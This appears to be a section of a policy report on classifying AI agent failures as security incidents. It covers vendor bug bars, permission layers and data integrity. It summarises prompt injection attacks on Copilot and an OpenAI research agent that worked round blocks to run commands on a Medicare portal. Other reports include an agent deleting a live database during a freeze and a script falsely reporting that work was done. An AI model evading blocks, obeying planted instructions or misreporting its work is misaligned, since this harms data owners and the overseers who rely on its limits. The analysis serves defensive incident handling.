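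The 199 responsible disclosures are flaws that somebody reported before there was much evidence of harm. Few count as harmful, largely because Kumar and colleagues count harm only when a real party suffered a consequence, so a successful demonstration on a live product does not qualify unless it affected someone. Two disclosures did qualify. In one, Copilot's cache returned private code and working secrets, and in the other, somebody used an exposed token to publish an unauthorised software package. The low count does not show that the remaining flaws were harmless, since an attacker might have used them if nobody had reported them.

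Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to reach 487 records, each with a supporting link and a verbatim quotation. One curator assigned the labels, and a second person reviewed them all. Because the reviewer could see the original labels, the review could catch mistakes but not measure how often two people working separately would agree. In the registry, an event counts as a "safety failure" only if no adversary supplied the trigger. That can be hard to establish from a public report, since an author who found no attacker may not have looked for a planted instruction.

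The curator flagged the agent's role as debatable in 113 records, where it was unclear whether the agent acted, was itself the target, or gave advice that a person then followed, as in case 6. Dropping these records changes the share of agent actions that did harm only from 33% to 32%, and reassigning them in the most extreme ways gives a range of 27% to 42%. This is reassuring about the agent's role, but the range does not allow for mistakes about whether there was an attacker, which is the label that matters most here.

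The harmful share also depends heavily on a few sources. Without the independent research site that supplies the most records, the harmful share among generative systems that acted rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. Each campaign counts as one record, so a malware campaign that hits a thousand companies has the same weight as one agent's mistake. This probably understates the harm from attacks, though the records also understate the harm from accidents, because some are never published.

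Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest bears on which events they collected and how they coded them. They planned a correction process independent of the company, but it was not running when they froze the data. The company might benefit from making agents look dangerous, although it is less clear whether it would benefit more from reports of attacks or of accidents.

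The registry exposes a weakness in how developers test agents. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a 2024 set of 1,054 test cases for agents that use tools. In every case, an attacker has planted an instruction in a tool's response. An agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong table during a routine task. Someone who associates agent security only with attackers may not notice that tests for such mistakes are missing.

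A count from Cyera, a data-security company, points in the same direction but deserves less weight. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports and identified 344 relevant cases between September 2023 and May 2026. They report that autonomous systems caused direct harm without an outside attacker in 188 of these cases, but elsewhere in the article they describe the 188 as cases that involved production environments. The article's three categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither 344 nor 188.

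Halamish and Tokarev used a language model to sort the reports, then checked the results by hand. Their cases include runaway cloud bills, which most companies would treat as a budgeting problem. They also drew on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Kumar and colleagues used its summaries for some events, so the two counts are not fully independent. The figure of 188 is best treated as one vendor's tally of published accidents, and it does not show what share of agent incidents lack an attacker.

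### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

In the hardest case for the attacker view, the agent itself was the intruder. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the model met repeated blocks and looked for ways around them. It gained "unauthorised access" to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it reached public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

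Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds detail from documents the government later tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. There it found a way to run instructions on the server by sending them through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records or credentials, deleted anything or set up continuing access.

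The government treated the event as a security matter from its announcement in September. The prime minister described a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The prime minister's department (PM&C) titled its review *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company describes the event as "a new kind of cyber incident" and promises work on how developers and governments should respond to such behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional". OpenAI also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI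 apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

No account of the breach identifies a person who wanted to attack the portal. OpenAI ran the agent but had asked it to do research. If an attacker has to be a person with hostile intent, the break-in was a malfunction, and Services Australia, which runs the portal, suffered no security incident. That is very hard to accept, because its staff had to find the weakness, close it and check what the agent had touched, as they would after a human break-in.

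The NIST categories do not fit well either. The portal was not an AI system, so the breach was not an attack on AI. Raunak and Cihon's malfunction category includes systems that pursue a goal by unwanted means. This describes the agent's behaviour well enough, but a team that works on malfunctions would not usually investigate a compromised government server. The event is most sensibly read as a malfunction for OpenAI and a security incident for Services Australia. It is hard to reach both conclusions with a definition based on the attacker's intent.

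Services Australia also could not have applied such a definition by itself. The agent's purpose was in OpenAI's records, and the agency could have seen only a stranger running commands on its server. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not write to the agency until 10 September. At the press conference, a journalist was still asking whether the AI had acted by itself or a foreign state was behind it.

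Labelling the breach a "security vulnerability" at first seems to have slowed the response even after OpenAI reported it. OpenAI used that term in an email to a public inbox for tip-offs, and Services Australia found the email about 36 hours later. After the weekend, its staff began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email. The delay had several causes, including the choice of inbox, but describing a completed break-in as a weakness probably contributed.

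In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), officials will consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but the review did not itself create a duty to report.

The breach also weakens the argument that attackers, unlike errors, adapt. When the agent was blocked, it tried something else, and when that failed, it moved to a different agency's website. A capable agent that keeps trying to finish a task can probe a system's defences much as a human intruder would, so responders may need to treat it as an adversary even when nobody intended an attack.

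Supporters of the attacker view could respond by dropping intent from the definition and counting anything that gets around a security control as an attacker. The Medicare agent would then count as an attacker, while a billing agent that confused two customers would not. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it depends on whether the agent went beyond the access it had been granted, rather than on whether anyone was hostile.

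## The view that a broken permission limit decides

Software companies already use a test of this kind when outsiders report flaws in their AI products. They ask whether the flaw lets anyone get data or do things that the system's rules prohibit. Engineers call the limits set by those rules security boundaries. The agent in the Medicare portal crossed one when it ran commands on a government server without an account. A billing agent that confuses two customers doesn't obviously cross one, because it is allowed to look up both customers and to email anyone.

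The authority view applies the same test to incidents, whether or not anybody meant harm. How well this works depends on what "authority" covers.

### How Microsoft, Google and OpenAI judge reported flaws

Microsoft rates reported flaws on a scale it calls a bug bar, which it extended to AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains. The flaw is critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything, as with EchoLeak, the crafted email that could make Copilot leak data. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft lists attacks that only influence the model's output as a third kind of impact. Microsoft (2025) explained that only some manipulated output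 leads to a security impact.

Google and OpenAI set out their criteria in the rules of their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The table compares how the three companies treat false content, data exfiltration (sending data to an attacker) and actions the user did not request.

| Company | False content | Data exfiltration | Unrequested actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Assesses it separately from security flaws, with no severity rating | Critical or important, depending on whether the victim must do something | The same two ratings, if an attacker gets privileged actions performed for another user |
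| Google | Directs reports to the feedback tool in each product | Pays up to $15,000 | Pays up to $20,000 for an attack that modifies a victim's account or data |
| OpenAI | Does not list it, and excludes content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Accepts it as a safety issue if the attacker's text works at least half the time | Accepts it as a safety issue if the harm is plausible and material |

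All three companies keep ordinary hallucinations out of their security programmes. Microsoft's content categories include false information only when it is "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", which a made-up balance is not. Google's programme does not cover hallucinations either, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google's reason, given in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, is that its feedback tools record the user's context and the model version, which its staff need to diagnose the behaviour.

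In an earlier set of criteria (2023), Google excluded incorrect output that offered no compelling attack scenario or feasible path to harm. It accepted reports of attackers manipulating a model's training data only when the resulting output changed a victim's account or data. A false figure could therefore be in scope if an attacker had caused it and the system then saved it to someone's account, but not if it only appeared on a screen.

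SecurityWeek reports that Google's current programme also covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. This condition goes beyond access, since an assistant may be allowed to open a user's files but lack the user's approval to send them anywhere.

OpenAI (2026) divides reports differently. It sends flaws that give users access "beyond authorized permissions" to its security bounty. In March 2026 it opened a separate safety bounty for serious risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. This second bounty covers agents that an attacker's text has hijacked. A flaw that let an outsider's email extract customer statements, as in case 5, could therefore be a safety issue at OpenAI and a critical vulnerability at Microsoft. OpenAI may treat hijacked agents separately because they use the victim's own permissions, so in a narrow sense nobody exceeds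 their permissions. The division is not strict, because OpenAI's staff can move reports between the programmes.

The safety bounty also covers potentially harmful actions by an agent even when no attacker is involved. Of the three companies' criteria, this comes closest to case 4, in which the billing agent deletes payment records by itself.

### Reports that Microsoft declined

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne's blog, Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the assistant. He also disguised a forbidden file as plain text to get it past Copilot's upload filter, and ran commands inside the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

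Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities" (quoted in HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click*). The company argued that Russell had crossed no defined security boundary, that the effects stayed within the user's own session, and that nobody gained unauthorised data or higher privileges.

Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. This is a good answer to the claim that such behaviour is an unavoidable limit of language models. It doesn't answer Microsoft's point about boundaries, because a weakness can be easy to fix and still not give anyone access to anything they shouldn't have.

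Microsoft has the better case on system prompts. Its bug bar explicitly excludes extracting system prompts. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, also holds that exposing a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. The danger arises if the prompt contains sensitive data or the developer relies on it to enforce security rules.

The upload filter is a less clear case. Microsoft's reasoning is about protecting users from one another, but an employer may also want to control what its staff upload to Copilot. An employee who gets a forbidden file past the filter could break the employer's rules without leaving their own session.

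Microsoft did act when an attacker could reach someone else's data. In the same month, it patched Reprompt, an attack in which one click on a link let an outsider extract data from the victim's Copilot session (TechRepublic, *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot*, 2026). It later patched SearchLeak, another data-theft attack, and rated it critical (CPO Magazine, *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain*).

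A disagreement between the security company Tenable and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, is harder to resolve. Tenable found that GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, could follow an instruction placed in a file name. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a test in which the assistant ran a script that sent a file's contents to an outside website. The attack did not succeed every time, and some of the actions needed the user's approval. Microsoft replied in October 2025 that this was not a security vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, a feature that lets users decide which folders to trust. Tenable rated the flaw medium severity and said no fix would follow.

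The outcome closely resembles one that Microsoft's own bug bar rates as important, since an outsider obtains a user's data after the user does something. The two companies disagree about what the user authorised by trusting the folder. Microsoft can point out that a malicious program in a trusted folder could steal files without using a language model. But a developer who trusts a folder and then types a greeting to the assistant has not asked it to send files to a stranger.

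Manipulated output can also be hard to classify. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden text in a Word document that makes Copilot alter the figures in a report. Copilot also copies the hidden text into the finished file, which can then affect the next document. The attacker need not see any of the victim's data, so vendors that looked only for stolen data would miss this attack. But the attacker gains the power to change a stranger's report, which the document's permissions would normally prevent. Microsoft's two fixes did not remove the underlying flaw.

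### A flaw in the product is not an incident at the customer

All these criteria help a vendor decide whether its product has a vulnerability, but they do not settle whether a customer has suffered an incident. If Tenable's attack worked on a real developer, that developer's employer would have lost a file to an outsider. The employer would have to find out what the file contained and whom to tell, regardless of Microsoft's view of Workspace Trust.

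OpenAI's threshold for prompt injection shows why vulnerabilities and incidents need different tests. An attack has to work at least half the time to qualify for the safety bounty, which is a sensible way to keep engineers from chasing flukes. But if an attack that works one time in ten steals a company's customer statements, the company has still had an incident. Reprompt, by contrast, was a serious vulnerability with no known incident, since HackingPassion reports that nobody had detected real attacks using it before the patch.

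A vendor also knows only the rules built into its product. It doesn't know that a customer forbids staff from emailing statements to a new address, or that an employee asked the agent to draft a message, not send it. A customer that adopts the vendor's test has to add these rules.

### Three layers of authority

For an agent, authority has at least three layers:

- **Credential:** what the agent's account lets it do. The mail server and the database enforce this.
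- **Task:** what the user asked the agent to do.
- **Policy:** what the organisation permits, whoever asks.

A human clerk works under the same three limits. Companies often give clerks more access than any one task needs and trust them to understand the request and follow the rules. An agent with a clerk's credentials may not understand the request or follow the rules.

A Copilot bug in early 2026 shows how one layer can fail while another holds. Companies can label emails confidential and use data loss prevention (DLP) rules to keep Copilot from processing them. A code error let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite those rules, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*. The bug came to light on 21 January and a fix followed in February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed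 confidential user emails to Copilot*.

Microsoft said the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. It conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. The users could already read their own emails, so the credential layer held. If they had asked for a summary, the task layer held too. The policy layer failed because the companies had decided that Copilot should not process those emails at all.

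OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), a summary of the same bug on a monitoring site, refers to "unauthorized access". A language model generated the summary, so it is poor evidence of what experts think. It may still be consistent with Microsoft's statement, which was about what people could see, whereas the companies' rules were about what Copilot could process.

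The same analysis applies to case 2 (the misdirected statement) and case 4 (the deleted payment records). If the agent's credentials allow it to email any address and delete any payment record, the result depends on what the user asked for and on the company's rules.

| What happens | Credential | Task | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks the agent to send a customer her statement, and it picks another customer's address | Within | Broken | Broken |
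| The employee types the wrong address, and the agent uses it | Within | Within | Broken |
| The employee asks the agent to remove duplicate payments, and it deletes a month of genuine ones | Within | Broken | Broken |
| The employee asks the agent to clear out old payments, and it deletes records the company has to keep | Within | Within | Broken |
| The employee asks the agent to delete records that are due for deletion, and it does | Within | Within | Within |

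Checking credentials cannot distinguish these events, because the agent had the necessary access every time. A company that checked only credentials would find no incident, even with a month of payments missing. Replit's agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, which evidently had not limited the agent's access.

The task layer identifies the agent's mistakes but misses the employee's. It also flags harmless departures from instructions. Suppose an employee asks for a draft email to a customer and the agent sends it. The agent has exceeded its instructions, but if the message is accurate and goes to the right person, few companies would call in a security team. The task layer is more useful for deciding what to fix. If the agent departed from the request, an engineer should look at the agent, and if it followed a bad request, the company may need a check on what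 employees can ask for.

The policy layer gives the most sensible labels. It counts both misdirected statements and both harmful deletions as incidents, but not the routine deletion. It therefore provides the baseline needed under the effect view to distinguish damage from ordinary housekeeping. As with the effect view, a company can label an event before knowing its cause. Applied at this layer, the authority view comes close to the SEC's reading of "unauthorized".

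The two views still differ when an agent breaks a rule without harming anything. If the billing agent opens a folder that company policy puts off limits and does nothing with the contents, the effect view gives little reason to call this an incident. On the authority view it is an incident, though probably a minor one. It is worth recording because an agent that ignored one limit may ignore another when more is at stake.

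### When the agent may do almost anything

Critics of the authority view point to how much access agents have. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports security experts as saying that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and that the problem is how much they have permission to see. If nobody restricted a file about planned layoffs, an employee who finds it through Copilot has broken no access rule.

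One problem with this view is that a company would report fewer incidents if it took fewer precautions. If it lets its agent read and change everything, the agent can never exceed its permissions, but a company that sets narrow permissions will see a violation whenever a limit fails.

Broad access also helps attackers. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), Tenable demonstrated a prompt injection that made an agent leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. The agent evidently had the access to do both. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* argues that prompt injection has no deterministic fix, so companies should limit the actions an agent can take. Narrower credentials would reduce the damage and make the credential layer a better test of whether wrong output is a security incident. But NIST's draft on agent identity acknowledges that it is hard to predict what access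 an agent will need.

Defenders of the authority view can reply that credentials are only one of the limits, and that a company can write down and enforce the others. The billing company could require that statements go only to the address on the customer's account, and that a second person approve the deletion of any payment record. Ordinary software can check that a tool call follows both rules before running it, regardless of why the model made the call.

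Some of this software is already on sale. Administrators can use data loss prevention (DLP) rules to stop Copilot from using certain content, and *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes an update that lets them add a compliance link to the message users see when Copilot is blocked. Microsoft also expects to release a control in January 2027 that would keep files and emails already classified as sensitive out of its Cowork agent's answers, even if they have no confidentiality label, according to *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026).

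However, writing a limit down doesn't enforce it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can carry a "Highly Confidential" label without any rule that makes Copilot act on the label. Even with a rule in place, he finds that information can leak through citations, file titles and uploads.

A written limit is enough to label incidents. If enforcement always worked, the agent could never break the rule and there would be nothing to label. The authority view is most useful when a company has stated a rule but its software has failed to apply it, as with the Copilot emails. A company with no written rules gets little from this view and will have to judge incidents by their effect on its data.

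Task limits are harder to write than policy limits because they change with each request. A company can partly solve this by giving the agent temporary access to one customer's records at a time. That would stop it from fetching the wrong customer's statement, but not from sending the right statement to the wrong address. And no permission system can determine what an employee meant by "tidy up the Jones account". The reply to the critics therefore works better for policy limits than for task limits.

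Policies can also be too broad. If the company's security policy says that the agent must always give customers the correct balance, every hallucinated figure breaks a rule. Case 1, in which the agent emails a made-up balance, then becomes a security incident merely because of the policy's wording. To avoid this, defenders of the view have to count only rules about who may see, change or destroy data, which makes case 1 a quality failure again.

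Case 3 is still difficult with that restriction. The agent has permission to write balances to the ledger, and it writes one that it made up. The company could call this an unauthorised change to the ledger, or an authorised change that is wrong.

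## Whether false information damages data integrity

Whether the billing agent damages the ledger's integrity by saving a made-up balance (case 3) depends on how integrity is defined. In the narrow sense used so far, integrity means freedom from improper change or destruction. The broad sense also requires the data to be correct. The difference is clearest with the emailed balance in case 1, which fails only the broad definition because it is false but changes no record.

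Security guidance often mixes the two senses of integrity. The University of Delaware's *Managing data integrity* describes integrity as protection against improper modification and, a few lines later, as the accuracy of information.

### Protection from improper change

US federal law uses the narrow sense. The statute that defines an incident, 44 U.S.C. 3552, describes integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and includes making sure information is authentic, but doesn't mention truth. However, "improper" can mean more than "unauthorised", and the statute doesn't define it. Sandhu and Jajodia (1990), who based their definition of database integrity on improper modification, thought there could be no universal answer to what is improper.

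Two older computer security models offer rules for deciding whether false information damages data integrity. In the one Kenneth Biba proposed in the 1970s, an organisation gives every program and piece of data an integrity level based on how much it trusts them. In the strict version, a program may not write to data above its own level, so an untrusted program cannot alter a trusted record. It also may not read data below its own level, so a trusted program cannot pick up bad data and pass it on.

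Suppose the company rates its ledger high for integrity and incoming email low. Under Biba's rules, no agent could both read customers' emails and write to the ledger. That would stop an instruction planted in an email from changing a balance, but it would also rule out much of the work the company wants the agent to do. If the company has rated the agent as highly as the ledger, the rules permit the agent to write anything there, including a made-up balance.

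David Clark and David Wilson published a more useful model in 1987. They were thinking of businesses, where much of the danger comes from fraud and mistakes by people who have every right to use the system. Their model works like this:

- The company decides which data to protect, such as ledger balances. Everything else, including whatever a user types in, counts as unprotected input.
- Only approved procedures may change protected data, and the company must certify that each one leaves valid data valid.
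- A procedure that takes in unprotected input must either turn it into valid data or reject it.
- Separate checks confirm that the protected data is valid now.
- Each user may run only certain procedures, the company splits sensitive jobs between people, and every change goes into a log.

An agent's output is best treated as unprotected input, however confident it sounds. An approved procedure would calculate the balance from the customer's charges and payments, and reject a figure from the agent that didn't match. If the company instead lets the agent write directly to the ledger, a made-up balance leaves protected data invalid. Under Clark and Wilson's model, case 3 is therefore an integrity failure, even though the agent had permission to write. The model also gives a workable definition of an "improper" change as one that bypasses the approved procedure or leaves the record invalid.

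The Clark-Wilson model does not guarantee that data is true. If the agent invents a €90 charge and the ledger still adds up, the books are consistent but false. Clark and Wilson partly dealt with this by including audits, in which someone checks the books against the outside world, and by splitting jobs so that one person's false entry has to get past another. These measures help keep data accurate, but only data that the company has chosen to protect, which would not normally include the email in case 1.

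### Integrity as accuracy

The broad sense is also old. Sandhu's *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity* ranks definitions from the most general to the most restrictive. Under the most general, by Courtney and Ware, data has integrity to the extent that its quality meets its users' expectations. Unlike the other four, this definition requires some things to happen as well as forbidding others. If a customer pays her bill and nobody records the payment for a month, the ledger falls short of its users' expectations even though no one has improperly changed it.

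Sandhu and Jajodia noted that database specialists went further and used "integrity" to mean accuracy or validity. They also reported a consensus among security researchers of the time that accuracy was part of integrity and integrity was part of security.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has revived this usage for AI. In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), he accepts the narrow sense but argues for a broader one, in which integrity means that data stays correct from collection until deletion. If a system fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data, he counts that as an "integrity breach", even if nobody manipulated anything. He compares this to a website that leaves personal data exposed, which he calls a privacy breach whether or not anyone looked at the data.

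This comparison conflates a breach with a vulnerability. If every figure in the ledger is right but nothing checks what the agent writes there, the company has a vulnerability but no event to investigate. Under Schneier's wording, this would already be a breach. That wording may help persuade engineers to add checks, but a security team can't open an incident until something has happened.

*The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (Ottenheimer and Schneier, 2025) divides the broad sense of integrity into four parts. Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of what goes into a system. Processing integrity concerns whether the system turns inputs into outputs correctly. Storage integrity concerns whether information stays correct while a system stores or sends it. Contextual integrity concerns whether information flows in ways that people would expect. Under this scheme,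 the emailed balance is a processing failure, and saving it in the ledger makes it a storage failure too.

Many of Ottenheimer and Schneier's examples involve no attacker. They include the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, caused by two pieces of software using different units, and a Facebook outage that began with one mistaken command. They also include biased pictures from an image generator, and a ChatGPT bug that showed people other users' conversations, which most security teams would call a loss of confidentiality. A category this wide doesn't help much in deciding which of an agent's mistakes to send to the security team, though Ottenheimer and Schneier mainly want people to build systems that can verify their own data. In March 2026, Schneier told a security conference that the industry had neglected integrity for too long, according to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026).

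Some catalogues of AI security threats also use the broad sense. They list confabulation, another word for hallucination, and classify inaccurate output as an integrity issue whose impact depends on context.

One objection is that a false sentence changes no protected data. In a comment under Schneier's essay, Clive Robinson argued that integrity means data gets from one point to another unchanged, so garbage that arrives as the same garbage has kept its integrity. Rasch (2020), in *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, makes the same distinction about evidence in court. A forensic examiner can show that a router's logs haven't changed since they were seized, but this doesn't establish that they were accurate.

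The usual technical controls support this reply. A hash function computes a short code from a piece of data, and the code changes if the data does. It can prove that a ledger entry is unchanged since the agent saved it, but not that the customer owes the money. IEEE's *Data Integrity* calls this lack of change storage-level integrity and distinguishes it from semantic integrity, where values are consistent with each other and follow the organisation's business rules. The made-up ledger balance would pass the hash check but fail a rule for calculating balances, if there is one. Neither check can show whether a sentence in an email is true.

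The reply works well for the email in case 1, but extending it to the ledger has an implication few security practitioners would accept. If integrity only meant that a system faithfully keeps whatever an authorized user enters, an embezzler who used a valid login to enter a false payment would not damage the integrity of the books. Clark and Wilson had this sort of case in mind.

### Accuracy as a separate duty under the GDPR

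The GDPR has a separate accuracy principle that covers false statements about people, so EU law does not need to stretch "integrity" to include them. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 5(1)(f), labelled "integrity and confidentiality", deals with security, including protection against unauthorised processing and accidental loss or damage. The duty to report a breach depends on a breach of security, so a company can break the accuracy rule without having a personal data breach.

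The privacy group noyb has used the accuracy principle against OpenAI twice. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything else about the person too.

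The second case was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer included his real home town and the right number of sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies only on the accuracy principle and alleges no security failure. It asks the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggests a fine.

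That is some evidence of how privacy lawyers classify invented facts, even very damaging ones, but it is limited because noyb presumably chose the ground it thought strongest and no regulator has ruled on it. The Irish data protection authority took over the Holmen complaint in 2025, and it was still pending 20 months after filing, according to noyb. The earlier complaint also went to Ireland, where it reached a complaint-handling unit in January 2025 (noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* gives the history). The OECD's AI monitor labels the Holmen case an "AI Incident" because of the harm to him (*ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations*, 2025). That label covers many kinds of harm and does not make the case a security incident.

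The two sides also disagree about whether any stored falsehood is left to correct. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT from before it added online search. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but argues that the false data may remain inside the system, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shares. However, a hallucination is new text and not a copy of a wrong entry in the training data, as Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, so there may be no wrong entry to find. Jansen also asks whether every invented statement about a real person is personal data in the first place, and suggests the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

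A balance in an email from the company that sends the bills looks like fact, so the customer in case 1 could probably rely on the accuracy principle. She could ask for a correction and complain to a regulator, although the noyb cases suggest that a complaint may take years. Calling the email a quality failure therefore still leaves her with legal protection.

### How stored records go wrong unnoticed

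An agent can also damage records during ordinary editing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work. The documents included computer code, sheet music and a non-profit organisation's accounting ledger.

It's hard to grade edits automatically because a complex edit can have many acceptable results. Laban and colleagues got around this by choosing edits that a second instruction could reverse. For example, a model split the ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merged the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. Each edit ran in a separate session, so the model had only the current files. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, a program compared the result with the original, using rules written for each field to ignore harmless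 differences in layout.

On average, the models lost half of the content. The three best did better, but still lost about a quarter:

| Model | Content preserved after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 55% |

A large error here is a drop of at least ten percentage points in a single round trip. These errors accounted for about 80% of all the damage. The typical document survived some round trips almost perfectly, then was badly damaged in a single one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but made it wrong. Someone who checks a ledger only by counting its rows would miss that kind of error.

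The percentages probably overstate what a company would see today. All the models date from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI's had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce such errors by verifying the results and using specialised tools. Four of the models scored six points lower on average when given basic tools for reading files and running code, though the researchers had not optimised the setup. Results also varied by field, and most models edited Python code almost without loss, perhaps because developers train models heavily on code.

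These errors count as integrity failures in both the narrow and the broad sense. The model had permission to edit the file, but nobody asked it to alter those entries. The test does not measure truth, so a ledger that began with a false balance and came back with the same one would get a perfect score.

Failures can also be hard to notice. The personal-assistant agent that Wu followed for eight weeks had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, which mostly kept passing during failures that went unnoticed for up to 60 days. This is partly because of how Wu chose the cases, but 67 of the checks also ran no code for months and reported a pass every time. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. Checks added afterwards would have blocked 13 from happening again.

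Only four of the 22 incidents involved fabricated content, and the 60-day failure was a backup that didn't run. Two of the four show how a stored error spreads. In one, a weekly review failed, and a fallback script assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review. The script then recorded in a status file that the language model had done its job. A few lines of ordinary code created the false record, without any hallucination, and the output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. In the other, the system saved a genuine automatic alert in the user's chat history as if it were part of the conversation. Thirty-six minutes later, when the user asked about something else, the misplaced alert led the model to tell him to give a background program full access to his disk, which was bad security advice.

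### From a false statement to a stored record

Suppose a customer owes €120 and the agent makes up a balance of €210. If the false figure is only in an email, it damages data integrity in the broad sense but not the narrow one, whereas once it is in the ledger, it damages integrity in both senses.

| What happens to the false balance | Narrow sense (no improper change) | Broad sense (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
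| The customer reads it in an email | Integrity intact | Integrity damaged |
| She believes it and pays €210 | Integrity intact | Integrity damaged, but no further |
| The agent saves it in the ledger | Integrity damaged | Integrity damaged |
| Other systems copy it from the ledger | Integrity damaged | Integrity damaged in each copy |

The payment matters most to the customer, but it doesn't affect the classification. A properly working ledger would correctly record that she paid €210 and is €90 in credit. On the narrow view, the company's data is therefore undamaged, while on the broad view the agent did the damage when it sent the email. On both views, the ledger would be damaged if an employee believed the email and entered its false figure of €210.

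The agreement about the ledger depends on reading "improper" as Clark and Wilson's model suggests. If the word meant only "unauthorised", someone could still say that the agent had permission and the ledger is merely wrong. The embezzler's false payment is a good reason to reject that narrower reading.

Some places where information is stored fall between an email and a ledger. A note in the customer's file that she owes €210 is more troublesome than the copy in the sent folder, because the next agent or employee to open the file may take it as fact. The sensible test is whether people or software treat the place as authoritative. If they do, the company should protect it like the ledger and treat a made-up entry there as damage to integrity. An agent's saved memory often meets this test, even if nobody thought of it as a record when they switched it on.

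Copying false information creates a practical problem more than a disagreement about meaning. If the ledger sends balances to a debt collector every night, the collector's system receives €210 exactly as the ledger holds it. The two systems will match, so comparing them makes the false figure look confirmed. Correcting the ledger may not correct the collector's copy. To find the true balance, an investigator has to check records that don't derive from the false entry, such as the original charges and the bank's record of what the customer paid.

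## Data sent to the wrong person, by mistake or by manipulation

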